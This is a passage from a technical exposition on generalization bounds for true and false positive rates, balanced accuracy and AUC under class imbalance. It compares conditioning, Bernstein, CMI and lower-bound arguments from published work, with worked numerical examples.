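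A better proof could not remove the difficulty entirely. For the 0-1 loss, a standard theorem restated in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) gives a single sample size that works for all distributions. It is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) shows that the FPR has no such sample size. Its example is a uniform distribution over k cases, of which only one is negative (the printed labelling function swaps the two classes). A sample that misses this case contains no information about the FPR, and n examples miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below 5% takes about 3k examples, and k can be arbitrarily large. Any useful bound for the rates must therefore involve the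 class counts or the class proportion.

### Treating the labels as fixed

Since the examples are i.i.d., the description of a case depends on its own label but not on anything else in the sample. Once we condition on the labels, n₊ and n₋ are constants. The descriptions of the n₊ positives are then independent draws from the distribution of positives, those of the n₋ negatives are independent draws from the distribution of negatives, and the two groups are independent of each other.

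For a classifier h chosen in advance, the sample TPR, written TPR_S(h), is then an average of n₊ independent terms, each equal to 1 with probability TPR(h) and to 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality applies with n₊ in place of n:

P(|TPR_S(h) − TPR(h)| ≥ ε, given the labels) ≤ 2·exp(−2n₊ε²).

McDiarmid's inequality now gives the same result. With the labels fixed, changing the features of a positive example changes the TPR by at most 1/n₊, and changing those of a negative example has no effect on it. Rare samples with only one positive no longer affect the bound unless the observed sample is one of them.

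For a class of N classifiers, allow a failure probability of δ/2 for each rate. The union bound then shows that, with conditional probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has a sample TPR within ε₊ of its population TPR and a sample FPR within ε₋ of its population FPR, where

ε₊ = √(ln(4N/δ) / (2n₊)) and ε₋ = √(ln(4N/δ) / (2n₋)).

Let M(h) = a·TPR(h) − b·FPR(h) + c be any linear rate measure, and M_S(h) its sample value. The constant c cancels in the difference between them, and the triangle inequality gives

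|M_S(h) − M(h)| ≤ |a|·ε₊ + |b|·ε₋

for all N classifiers at once.

Conditioning once is enough for the whole class of classifiers because the denominators depend only on the labels, so every classifier's TPR is an average over the same n₊ positives. By contrast, the numerator and denominator of precision, the share of predicted positives that really are positive, both depend on the classifier (*The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition*, 2009).

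The Rademacher argument also works again if we give the imaginary second sample the same labels as the real one. Each swap then exchanges two positives or two negatives, so it leaves the denominators unchanged and flips one sign. For an infinite class, ε₊ becomes 2R₊ + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n₊)), where R₊ is the Rademacher complexity of the class on n₊ positives, and ε₋ has the same form for the n₋ negatives.

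Adding the two errors is simple but slightly wasteful, since it allows for both rates being as wrong as possible in the unfavourable direction. With the labels fixed, M_S(h) is itself a sum of independent terms (plus a constant). A positive's term varies over a range of |a|/n₊ and a negative's over a range of |b|/n₋. Hoeffding's inequality allows terms with different ranges, so it can be applied to the whole sum, and the uniform error is then at most

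√((a²/n₊ + b²/n₋) · ln(2N/δ) / 2).

This is always smaller than |a|·ε₊ + |b|·ε₋. For balanced accuracy with classes of equal size, it is smaller by a factor of at least √2. When one class is rare, the reduction is modest, because most of the error comes from that class either way.

### The classifier with the best sample value

Let ĥ be the classifier in the class with the highest sample value of M, let h* be the one with the highest population value, and write ε for |a|·ε₊ + |b|·ε₋. Whenever the uniform bound holds, the last step of the standard proof carries over with the inequalities reversed and gives

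M(ĥ) ≥ M(h*) − 2ε.

The bound covers every classifier the algorithm could choose, so it holds however the algorithm finds ĥ. The algorithm may, for instance, weight the training examples by the observed class counts.

The factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary. One ε covers the error in the sample value of ĥ, and the other covers the error in the sample value of h*. Because h* does not depend on the sample, its bound needs to cover only one classifier. Splitting δ equally among four one-sided events, one for each rate of ĥ and of h*, leaves ε unchanged for ĥ but replaces ln(4N/δ) with ln(4/δ) for h*.

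### Removing the conditioning

So far the guarantee is conditional on the labels. For every label sequence that contains both classes, it fails with probability at most δ. If we treat the error bound as infinite when a class is missing, the failure probability averaged over all label sequences is also at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds without conditioning, with ε₊ and ε₋ computed from the observed class counts. This is the form to use once the data are collected, because the counts are then known.

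Someone planning a study doesn't know the counts yet and needs a bound in terms of n and π. This takes one more fact, that n₊ is unlikely to fall far below its expected value nπ. The relative Chernoff bound, one of the tools listed in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, limits the chance that a count of independent events falls short of its expected value by a given fraction. For a shortfall of one half it gives

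P(n₊ < nπ/2) ≤ exp(−nπ/8),

and the same holds for the negatives with 1 − π in place of π. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−nπ/8) − exp(−n(1 − π)/8), every classifier in the class satisfies

|M_S(h) − M(h)| ≤ |a|·√(ln(4N/δ) / (nπ)) + |b|·√(ln(4N/δ) / (n(1 − π))).

The relative form of the bound is important when positives are rare. Hoeffding's inequality bounds P(n₊ < nπ/2) only by exp(−nπ²/2). With n = 50,000 and π = 0.01, this is 8%, whereas the Chernoff bound is about 7·10⁻²⁸. The Chernoff term falls below 5% once the expected number of positives reaches 24. It is 0.2% for 51 expected positives, which is the number of tornadoes in Finley's record. In most applications the term is negligible compared with δ.

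### A worked example

Suppose a team chooses among N = 1,000 classifiers using 50,000 labelled examples, 500 of them positive, and wants a guarantee that holds with 95% probability (δ = 0.05). Then ln(4N/δ) = ln(80,000) = 11.29. For accuracy, the standard bound for decomposable losses uses ln(2N/δ) = 10.60, because only one average must be controlled.

| Measure | Examples in the average | Uniform error |
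|---|---|---|
| TPR | 500 | 0.106 |
| FPR | 49,500 | 0.011 |
| Balanced accuracy | both classes, half weight each | 0.058 |
| Youden's J | both classes, full weight each | 0.117 |
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.010 |

The error for balanced accuracy, 0.058, is nearly six times the error for accuracy on the same data. The 500 positives account for 0.053 of it and the 49,500 negatives for 0.005. If the best classifier on the sample has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 there, the team can conclude that its balanced accuracy on the population is between 0.742 and 0.858. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole weighted sum reduces the error from 0.058 to 0.052.

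The chosen classifier's balanced accuracy is at most 2 · 0.058, or 0.117, below the best among the 1,000. The refinement for h* reduces this bound to 0.095. The corresponding bound for accuracy, without the refinement, is 0.021. If the team had wanted a guarantee before collecting the data, knowing only that π = 0.01, it would have had to allow for as few as 250 positives, which would have raised the error for the TPR from 0.106 to 0.150.

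These upper bounds hold for any 1,000 classifiers, and typical errors are smaller. For example, if many of the classifiers are nearly identical, the union bound counts almost the same event many times.

### The argument in recent proofs

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, use the same conditioning for a more complicated problem, in which synthetic examples are added to the rarer class in the training set. They aim for a low balanced risk, the unweighted average of the expected losses in the two classes. Their main example of a loss is cross-entropy, which they bound by keeping predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. The argument therefore works for any bounded loss averaged within each class, not just for error counts.

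Their proof first fixes the labels, which makes the class counts constants. A lemma then bounds the largest gap between sample and population loss for one i.i.d. sample, using symmetrisation for the expected gap and McDiarmid's inequality for the fluctuations around it. They apply the lemma to the real examples of each class and to three other averages that their method requires, two over synthetic examples and one over a subset of the majority class. These averages overlap, but a union bound can still combine the five results because it doesn't require independence. They then add the errors and compare the learned model with the best one, as above. Apart from a term for the distortion that the synthetic data introduce, the bound on the excess risk is proportional to the sum of 1/√m over the five averages, where m is the number of examples in each.

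Their theorem remains conditional on the labels and assumes that the rarer class's share of the sample lies between two fixed constants. They do remove the conditioning on the generator that produces the synthetic examples. The generator is fitted to the data, so the synthetic examples are independent of one another only once it is fixed. Because the failure probability is at most δ for every fitted generator, it is also at most δ on average. This is the same reasoning that removes the conditioning on the labels.

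A similar proof works for Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises the error on one class while keeping the error on the other below a limit. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) bounds each class's error uniformly from a separate sample of that class, so there is no random denominator. The two bounds have failure probabilities δ₀ and δ, so the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ₀ − δ.

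### Bounded differences with high probability

A different repair keeps McDiarmid's inequality and deals with the freakish samples separately. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, considers a function f of n independent inputs that satisfies the bounded-differences condition only on a set 𝒴 of well-behaved samples. Let p be the probability that a sample falls outside 𝒴, and m the expected value of f given that it falls inside. Then

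P(f − m ≥ ε) ≤ p + exp(−2(ε − p·c̄)² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

where c̄ is the sum of the constants cᵢ, and ε is at least p·c̄. Outside 𝒴, f can behave in any way at all and can even be unbounded.

The obvious proof, which conditions on the sample being in 𝒴 and then applies McDiarmid's inequality, usually fails because conditioning makes the inputs dependent, as Combes warns. If we know that a sample has at least 250 positives, for instance, learning that one example is negative makes the others slightly more likely to be positive. The inputs stay independent if 𝒴 restricts each one separately, as it does when we fix the entire sequence of labels.

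Combes instead replaces f with a function that equals f on 𝒴 and satisfies the bounded-differences condition everywhere. At any sample x, the new function equals the smallest value of f(y) + d(x, y) over all y in 𝒴, where d(x, y) is the sum of the constants cᵢ for the inputs in which x and y differ. McDiarmid's inequality applies to this function, whose mean exceeds m by at most p·c̄. The result has to be centred on m because rare, extreme values can distort the overall mean of f. For example, a function of n fair coin tosses that equals 2ⁿ if all of them come up tails and 0 otherwise has mean 1, although its value is almost always 0.

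For the TPR, let 𝒴 contain the samples with at least nπ/2 positives. By the Chernoff bound, p is at most exp(−nπ/8). One replacement within 𝒴 moves the TPR by at most 2/(nπ), so every cᵢ can have this value. (To get from one sample in 𝒴 to another without leaving the set, turn negatives into positives first and positives into negatives last.) Since 𝒴 depends only on the labels, m is exactly the population TPR. Ignoring the terms with p, which are tiny, the error for one classifier is

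√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) / π.

In the worked example, with π = 0.01, this comes to 1.21 for a single classifier and 2.1 for all 1,000. Since the TPR lies between 0 and 1, neither figure is informative. Conditioning on the labels gives 0.061 and 0.106. The first two figures are so much larger because the inequality gives all 50,000 examples the same constant, as if each were a positive, although about 49,500 of them are negatives that don't enter the TPR. The negatives can't be given a smaller constant, because McDiarmid's condition allows any example to be replaced with a positive. Choosing a set 𝒴 with a higher minimum number of positives can at best halve the error.

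The loss is much smaller if the classes are balanced (π = 0.5). With everything else unchanged, the uniform error for the TPR is then 0.043 by this route and 0.015 by conditioning. The inequality is more useful where there is no convenient way to condition. For example, *Quality control in sublinear time* (Marcussen, Rubinfeld and Sudan, 2025) includes it among the tools for its work on counting small patterns in random graphs, and derives a version for bounded non-negative functions.

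### Conditional mutual information

The bounds so far depend on the number or richness of the classifiers an algorithm could choose. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, instead measure how much the algorithm's output reveals about its training data. Their setup has n pairs of examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution. For each pair, a fair coin toss decides which example goes into the training set, and the other is used only for comparison. The algorithm's conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much information its output gives about the coin tosses to someone who can see all 2n examples. It is 0 if the algorithm ignores its data and n·ln 2 if the output reveals the whole training set. An algorithm that chooses from N classifiers has a CMI of at most ln N.

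For a decomposable loss between 0 and 1, the expected difference between sample and population loss is at most √(2·CMI/n) in absolute value. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove bounds for losses that depend non-linearly on the whole sample. One uses worst-case sensitivities, the same constants as in McDiarmid's inequality, so it is useless for the TPR. Another requires only that the sensitivity is small with high probability over the n pairs.

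They apply this theorem to the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting one half. The sample AUC is a sum over pairs of one positive and one negative, divided by n₊·n₋. Their proof first replaces this random denominator with its approximate expected value, π(1 − π)n². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of n₊, shows that the replacement rarely matters much. The numerator can then be handled by the refined theorem, because a single example has a limited effect on it. They conclude that the sample AUC of the algorithm's output differs from its population AUC by more than ε with probability at most

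(48·CMI + 149) / (ε²·π(1 − π)·n).

This result also covers balanced accuracy. Suppose the score is just the classifier's label, +1 or −1. A positive then scores higher than a negative with probability TPR·(1 − FPR), and adding half the probability of a tie gives (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is balanced accuracy. The same algebra holds for the sample values.

In the worked example, the CMI is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9. For a failure probability of 5%, the resulting bound on the error in balanced accuracy is 4.4, compared with 0.058 from conditioning. The team would need about 280 million examples instead of 50,000 to bring the bound down to 0.058. Much of this gap is due to the constants 48 and 149, which Steinke and Zakynthinou say they did not try to tighten. They also note that the dependence on n and π is roughly right, since the variance of the sample AUC for a fixed classifier can be about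 1/(π(1 − π)n).

The CMI bound's dependence on the failure probability δ is a more basic weakness. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% requires 100 times as many examples with the CMI bound but only 41% more with conditioning, because δ then appears only inside a logarithm.

The CMI bound applies even to algorithms with too many possible outputs for a union bound to be useful. For instance, if an algorithm's output depends on only k of its training examples, its CMI is at most k·ln(2n), however many classifiers it could produce. The CMI also doesn't depend on the loss, so calculating it once for an algorithm gives bounds for its error rate, balanced accuracy and AUC.

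## How does the error bound depend on the rarer class?

Researchers have published error bounds for the TPR of order 1/√(nπ) and, from a cruder proof, of order 1/(π√n), where n is the sample size and π is the proportion of positives. About 738 positives are enough to estimate one fixed classifier's TPR to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If 1% of examples are positive, a sample of about 73,800 contains that many on average, whereas the cruder bound requires about 7.4 million examples. Estimating accuracy equally well takes 738 examples of any kind.

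### The bound of order 1/(π√n)

For someone who knows π, the TPR is the expected value of a reward that equals 1/π for a correctly labelled positive and 0 for every other example. The sample average of these rewards has n independent terms between 0 and 1/π, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|average − TPR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nπ²ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is therefore at most

(1/π)·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

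This bound is 1/π times the bound for accuracy. For an error of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, the accuracy bound requires ln(40)/(2·0.05²), or about 738, examples. The TPR bound requires 738/π², which is about 7.4 million if π = 0.01.

Another argument leads to the same order without a known π. The TPR is q/π, where q is the probability that an example is a correctly labelled positive. The sample shares q̂ and π̂ are both ordinary averages. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, each is within t = √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) of its population value with probability at least 1 − δ. Since

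q̂/π̂ − q/π = [(q̂ − q) − TPR·(π̂ − π)] / π̂,

the error in the TPR is at most 2t/(π − t), provided that t is smaller than π. This is about 2t/π, so the order is again 1/(π√n), but the constant is larger. With π = 0.01, an error of 0.05 now requires about 37 million examples. It is easy to end up with such a bound. Khim, Xu and Singh (2020), in *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors*, for example, bound the errors in confusion-matrix entries that they define as shares of the whole sample, and getting from there to the TPR requires this division.

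### Using the small variance of a rare event

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, so it has to cover the worst case for that range. For a range of 1, the worst case is a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a variance of 1/4. The indicator that an example is a correctly labelled positive is also 0 or 1, but it equals 1 with probability at most π, so its variance is at most π.

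Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If n independent terms have mean 0 and variance at most σ², and never lie further than 1 from 0, then

P(|average| ≥ s) ≤ 2·exp(−ns² / (2σ² + 2s/3)).

Solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is at most σ·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n) + 2·ln(2/δ)/(3n) in absolute value.

To apply this to the TPR, look again at the numerator in the formula for q̂/π̂ − q/π. Because q = TPR·π, it simplifies to q̂ − TPR·π̂, which is a single average. A correctly labelled positive contributes 1 − TPR to it, a missed positive contributes −TPR, and a negative contributes 0. The terms have mean 0 and variance π·TPR·(1 − TPR), which is at most π/4. Bernstein's inequality bounds the average, and dividing by π̂, which is close to π, gives an error of about

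√(ln(2/δ) / (2nπ)) + 2·ln(2/δ)/(3nπ).

The sample size and the class proportion now appear only as the product nπ, the expected number of positives. When nπ is large, the first term dominates and the bound is of order 1/√(nπ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same average would again give (1/π)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The improvement comes entirely from replacing a variance of 1/4 with one of π/4.

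Conditioning on the labels gives the same rate more simply, since the error is then at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n₊)) and n₊ is usually close to nπ. It removes the negatives from the calculation, whereas Bernstein's inequality keeps them but accounts for their adding nothing to the variance. Conditioning also gives slightly better constants. If we allow a 4% chance of failure for the numerator and 1% for π̂ falling too far below π, the Bernstein argument requires about 101,000 examples at π = 0.01.

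The looser bound is 1/√π times the tighter one. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, so the looser one requires 1/π times as many examples to guarantee the same error. The table gives the sample sizes for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| π | Accuracy | TPR, bound of order 1/√(nπ) | TPR, bound of order 1/(π√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 738 | 1,476 | 2,951 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 7,380 | 73,800 |
| 0.01 | 738 | 73,800 | 7.4 million |
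| 0.001 | 738 | 738,000 | 738 million |

For Finley's record of 51 tornadoes among 2,803 occasions, the tighter bound limits the error in the TPR to 0.19. The looser bound is 1.41, which is uninformative because the TPR lies between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Sample sizes for planning

A sample of 73,800 examples contains 738 positives on average, so it has about an even chance of containing fewer. About 78,400 examples give a 95% chance of at least 738 positives. Someone who can keep collecting data until they have 738 positives doesn't need to plan for the extra examples in advance.

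The number of positives required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.01 requires about 18,400. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. For the bound to cover 1,000 classifiers at once, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2,000/δ), which raises the number of positives required for an error of 0.05 from 738 to about 2,120.

For a linear rate measure a·TPR − b·FPR + c, Hoeffding's inequality for the whole weighted sum, with the expected class counts in place of the actual ones, gives

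n = (a²/π + b²/(1 − π)) · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With a = b = 1/2, the factor in front is 1/(4π(1 − π)), so balanced accuracy needs that many times as many examples as accuracy for the same error bound. The factor is 1 when the classes are equally common, about 2.8 at π = 0.1 and about 25 at π = 0.01. Keeping the error in balanced accuracy within 0.05 at π = 0.01 therefore takes about 18,600 examples, of which 186 are positive. Youden's J needs four times as many, about 74,500, for the same error of 0.05, because any error in balanced accuracy is doubled in J.

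If positives are the common class, the same formula applies with the roles reversed, and the FPR becomes the harder rate to estimate accurately. Small classes also cause problems for methods that use estimated class error rates during training. In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) note that the expected squared error of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of examples in the class. Some algorithms repeatedly shift weight towards the classes with the highest estimated error, and with few examples the weights can oscillate or converge to the wrong values. Choi and Seo's alternative uses only the identity of the worst class.

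### Where published bounds stand

Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *Learning the dependence structure of rare events*, use the small variance of rare events to bound estimation error for extremes, such as several assets in a portfolio crashing together. For a family of events that all lie within one rare region of probability p, the sample frequencies are, with high probability, all within about √(pV/n) of the true probabilities, where V is the VC dimension of the family. Dividing by p gives an error of order √(V/(np)) in the conditional probabilities, and they call np the effective sample size. The ordinary VC inequality would give 1/(p√n). If the rare region is the set of positives, p is π and the conditional probabilities include the TPR.

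Goix and colleagues note that an older inequality by Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives nearly the same result, with an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of n. Their bound contains an unspecified constant. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) derives a similar inequality with an explicit constant.

*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless has a bound containing 1/(π√n). The paper studies weighted sums of the expected losses in each class, including the worst case over a set of possible weights. For each class, the bound has a complexity term, which reflects the richness of the set of classifiers, and a confidence term, which depends on δ. The complexity term is already of order 1/√(nπ). With two classes, the confidence term for the rarer one is √(ln(2/δ)/(2π²n)), which is what Hoeffding's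 inequality gives for a loss of range 1/π. With 50,000 examples and π = 0.01, it equals 0.61, ten times the 0.061 that conditioning gives.

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, criticise this term because a bound of order 1/(π√n) is uninformative once π falls to 1/√n, even though the sample may contain many positives. For instance, a million examples with π = 0.001 contain about 1,000 positives. For this sample, the looser bound on the TPR's error is 1.36, and the tighter one is 0.043.

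The criticism is right about Xu and colleagues' confidence term. Aghbalou and colleagues also attribute the rate 1/(π√n) to Menon and others (2013) and Koyejo and others (2014), but this attribution is less well supported. In their introduction, they describe Menon's results as asymptotic, for a fixed π, and Koyejo's as a study of consistency, which means reaching the best possible performance in the limit of infinite data. Such results don't specify how the error depends on π.

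### A uniform bound for real-valued losses

Theorem 3.2 of Aghbalou and colleagues covers a whole class of functions at once, and the functions can be real-valued losses such as cross-entropy as well as error counts. All of them must lie between −U and U. The class must also be of "VC type", a condition on its richness with parameters v and A: for every distribution and every ε between 0 and 1, fewer than (A/ε)^v balls of radius εU cover it. The exponent v plays the part of a dimension. Let σ₊² be the largest variance that any function in the class has among positives, let K be a universal constant, and write Λ for ln(KAU/(δσ₊√π)). Suppose that

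nπ ≥ (U²/σ₊²)·v·Λ and nπ ≥ 8·ln(1/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every function's average over the positives in the sample differs from its expected value among positives by at most

K·σ₊·√(v·Λ / (nπ)).

The proof follows the Bernstein argument above, with an inequality that bounds all the numerators at once. The condition involving v keeps the smaller term in Bernstein's inequality below the main one. By a Chernoff bound, the other condition makes π̂ very likely to be at least π/2.

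The theorem shows how the error scales but is useless for choosing a sample size, because the inequality used in its proof has constants of 60 and 9,216. For error counts with π = 0.01 and with v and A equal to 1, the smallest values allowed, the proof requires more than 25 million positives for an error of 0.05. The logarithm in the bound also grows slowly as π shrinks. Conditioning avoids this growth.

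Aghbalou and colleagues cite an earlier bound of order 1/√(nπ) from Neyman–Pearson classification, but it assumes fixed class counts, and they say it is unclear how to use it when the counts are random. The conditioning argument already covers random counts. They also reject a related result because its failure probability includes an extra term, exp(−nπ²), which is close to 1 when π is much smaller than 1/√n. A relative Chernoff bound avoids such a term. Their main advance is therefore the general losses they cover and the consequences they draw from the theorem, more than the rate.

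One consequence is Corollary 3.3, which concerns the classifier that minimises the balanced risk on the sample. If π is at most 1/2 and the conditions of the theorem hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ its excess risk is at most

K·σ_max·√((v/(nπ))·ln(KAU/(δσ_min√π))),

where σ_max and σ_min are the larger and smaller of the values of σ for the two classes. The statement refers to the classifier trained with the true π in the weights, but the proof is about the one trained with π̂, which is the one people can compute.

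The corollary allows π to shrink as the sample grows. A single population has a fixed π, but some problems are better described by a shrinking one. In studies of extremes, for example, the positives may be the k largest of n observations, with k growing more slowly than n. The excess risk still goes to zero as long as nπ grows without limit and faster than the logarithmic factor.

### Fast rates

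The excess risk can shrink much faster than 1/√(nπ) if the loss satisfies a Bernstein condition. Take a classifier g and the best classifier g*, and let D be the difference between their losses on an example (g's minus g*'s), multiplied by 1 − π if the example is positive and by π if it is negative. The expected value of D is 2π(1 − π) times g's excess balanced risk. The Bernstein condition requires E[D²] ≤ B·E[D] for some constant B, so a classifier that is nearly as good as g* also has nearly the same loss as g* on most examples.

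Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument runs as follows. By Bernstein's inequality, the sample average of D is within √(B·E[D]/n) of E[D]. For the classifier that minimises the weighted sample loss, the sample average of D is at most 0. Hence E[D] ≤ √(B·E[D]/n), which means that E[D] ≤ B/n. Dividing by 2π(1 − π) shows that the excess balanced risk is at most about

B / (2nπ(1 − π)).

Dividing by π gave a loose bound when the undivided error was of order 1/√n. Here the undivided error is of order 1/n, so dividing by π gives 1/(nπ), the usual fast rate with the expected number of positives, nπ, in place of the sample size n. With 500 expected positives, 1/√(nπ) is 0.045 and 1/(nπ) is 0.002.

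Corollary 4.4 of Aghbalou and colleagues makes this precise, with an additional factor of about v·ln(√n/δ). The weights in its excess risk use π̂, and whether the true π can replace it is an open question. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that the Bernstein condition holds for losses that are strongly convex and don't change too abruptly. Logistic regression meets these conditions if the features and coefficients are bounded and neither class's features are confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. If the coefficient vector has length at most u, the constant B is of order e^u. At u = 10, the value in their simulations, this is about 22,000, so the bound is informative only with a very large number of positives.

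Fast rates also don't reduce the 738 positives needed to estimate a trained classifier's TPR, because they only bound how far its expected loss is from the lowest in its hypothesis class.

### What the simulations show

Aghbalou and colleagues tested their results on artificial data with two features and π = n^(−a) for various a between 0 and 1. The features in each class follow a Student t distribution, centred at (0, 0) for negatives and at (1, 1) for positives, with a wider spread for positives.

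They trained logistic regression with balanced weights on samples of 100 to 10,000 examples, with a equal to 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The excess balanced risk fell in line with the curve 1/(nπ). This rate is easiest to distinguish from 1/√(nπ) when a = 1/3, because the expected number of positives grows from about 22 to 464, so 1/(nπ) falls by a factor of 22 and 1/√(nπ) by only 4.6. With a = 2/3, the factors are 4.6 and 2.2, which are harder to tell apart.

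The fast rate appeared even though the data violate the assumptions behind it. The theory requires bounded features, but t distributions are unbounded, and the one used for positives has infinite variance because it has only 1.1 degrees of freedom. The simulations also used the true π to measure the excess risk, which saved computation but is not covered by the corollary. The results suggest that the fast rate holds more widely than the proof shows, though they cover only one pair of distributions.

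Their other experiment concerns nearest neighbours. The usual method labels a case positive if most of its k nearest training examples are positive. When positives are rare this almost never happens, so the balanced version says "positive" whenever the share of positives among the k neighbours is at least π̂. Theorem 3.4 compares the estimate of η(x)/π, the probability of a positive relative to its average, with the true value. For d features, under smoothness conditions, the largest error over all x is of order

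√(ln n / (kπ)) + (k/n)^(1/d).

The second term reflects the distance to the neighbours, which grows with k. The first term is noise and depends on kπ, roughly the expected number of positives among the neighbours. With k = 100 and π = 0.01, a typical case has only one positive neighbour, however large the training set is. The method is consistent if kπ grows faster than ln n while k/n goes to zero.

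For a heat map of the balanced error, they fixed n at 10,000 and varied π from 0.1 to 0.001 and k from 10 to 1,000, with 20 simulations for each combination. The classifier does well when kπ is large, but its error stays near 0.5, no better than guessing, when kπ is small. Many of these failures come from averaging over too few neighbours. A lack of positives cannot explain them all, because the training sets contained between 10 and 1,000 positives on average, depending on π. Six real data sets, from which they randomly removed positives to vary π, show a similar but noisier boundary.

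Aghbalou and colleagues take the map as support for the claim that the method is consistent if and only if kπ goes to infinity. But consistency describes how the method behaves as n grows, so a map for a single sample size can only illustrate the claim.

### Bounds for oversampled data

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the rate to training sets balanced by adding positives. Random oversampling adds copies of existing positives. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial ones at random points on the line between a positive and one of its k nearest positive neighbours.

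Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, compare training on oversampled data with training on a sample in which the two classes are equally common from the start. For random oversampling, their bound on the excess risk is, up to constants, the one for 2n₊ examples from the balanced distribution, multiplied by

(1 + √(n₊·ln(2n₊) / (n₋ − n₊)))².

With 500 positives and 49,500 negatives, this factor is 1.6. The bound for these 50,000 examples is therefore about as tight as the bound for a balanced set of 1,000, which agrees with the rate 1/√(nπ).

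For SMOTE, the bound has an extra term of order (k/n₊)^(1/d), because an artificial positive lies some distance from any real one. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) find a term of the same order, in addition to the usual 1/√n₊, in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*. With 500 positives, k = 5 and d = 10 features, (k/n₊)^(1/d) is 0.63 and 1/√n₊ is 0.045. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that SMOTE does worse, but Xia and Klusowski report experiments that agree with their theory.

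Xia and Klusowski also prove fast rates, under assumptions about the loss similar to those of Aghbalou and colleagues. They further assume that the true balanced probabilities belong to the class of functions the algorithm can choose from. Their bound includes a penalty for the difference between the distributions of synthetic and real positives. A generator has only the n₊ real positives to learn from, so producing many synthetic examples does not make up for having few real ones.

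### Why no method can do better in general

Only positives carry information about the TPR, and a two-point argument turns this into a lower bound. Suppose two populations have the same π and differ only in the classifier's TPR, which is 0.5 + ε in one and 0.5 − ε in the other. An estimate of the TPR with error below ε would tell them apart, because it would exceed 0.5 only in the first population. The negatives don't help to distinguish the populations, since their distribution is the same in both, and each positive gives only as much information as one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε.

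The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data distinguish two distributions. For one toss of the coin it is 2ε·ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)), which is at most 8.8ε² when ε ≤ 1/4. An example is positive with probability π, so the divergence for n independent examples is at most 8.8nπε². By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two possible data distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event) is at most ε·√(4.4nπ). Any rule for guessing the population errs with probability at least (1 − distance)/2 in one of the two. If the expected number of positives, nπ, is at least 1, then ε = 1/(4√(nπ)) is at most 1/4, and the distance is at most 0.53. Every method therefore has an error of at least 1/(4√(nπ)) with probability more than 23% in one of the populations.

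The same coins show how far the 738 could be reduced. For an error of 0.05, the probabilities of heads are 0.55 and 0.45, and the best rule for telling the coins apart is to go with the majority of the tosses. This rule needs about 270 tosses to reduce the chance of choosing the wrong coin to 5%. No method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence from many fewer than 270 positives, so better inequalities could reduce the 738 by a factor of 2.7 at most.

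Choosing a classifier is no easier. Suppose there are two types of positives, and two classifiers that agree on every negative but each detect only one type, a different one for each. If the types make up shares of 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε of the positives, picking the wrong classifier lowers the TPR by 2ε, and avoiding the mistake requires the same coin tosses. This doesn't contradict the fast rates, because they rely on the Bernstein condition, which rules out cases like this one where the classifiers disagree on every positive however small ε is.

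*Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* proves a general result of this kind for minimising misses under a limit on the FPR. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable excess error in the worst case is √(d/m), even when the other class's distribution is known exactly. Here d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, and m counts only examples of the class whose error is being minimised. The result requires the set to contain two classifiers like those in the example, with at least one point that both label negative and, for each classifier, a point that only it labels positive. Every set of classifiers with VC dimension 3 or more contains such a pair.

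When the classifiers are thresholds on a single score, a learner who knows the distribution of negatives can maximize the TPR under a limit on the FPR without looking at any positives. Lowering the threshold never reduces the TPR, so the learner can choose the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit. Maximizing balanced accuracy still requires information about the positives, because lowering the threshold raises both rates, and whether the gain in TPR outweighs the rise in FPR depends on how many positives lie between the old threshold and the new one.

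Ahmad and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether consistent estimation is possible if nπ does not go to infinity. In general, the TPR cannot be estimated consistently in that case. If nπ stays at 3, for example, the chance that a sample contains no positives stays at about 5%, however large n becomes.

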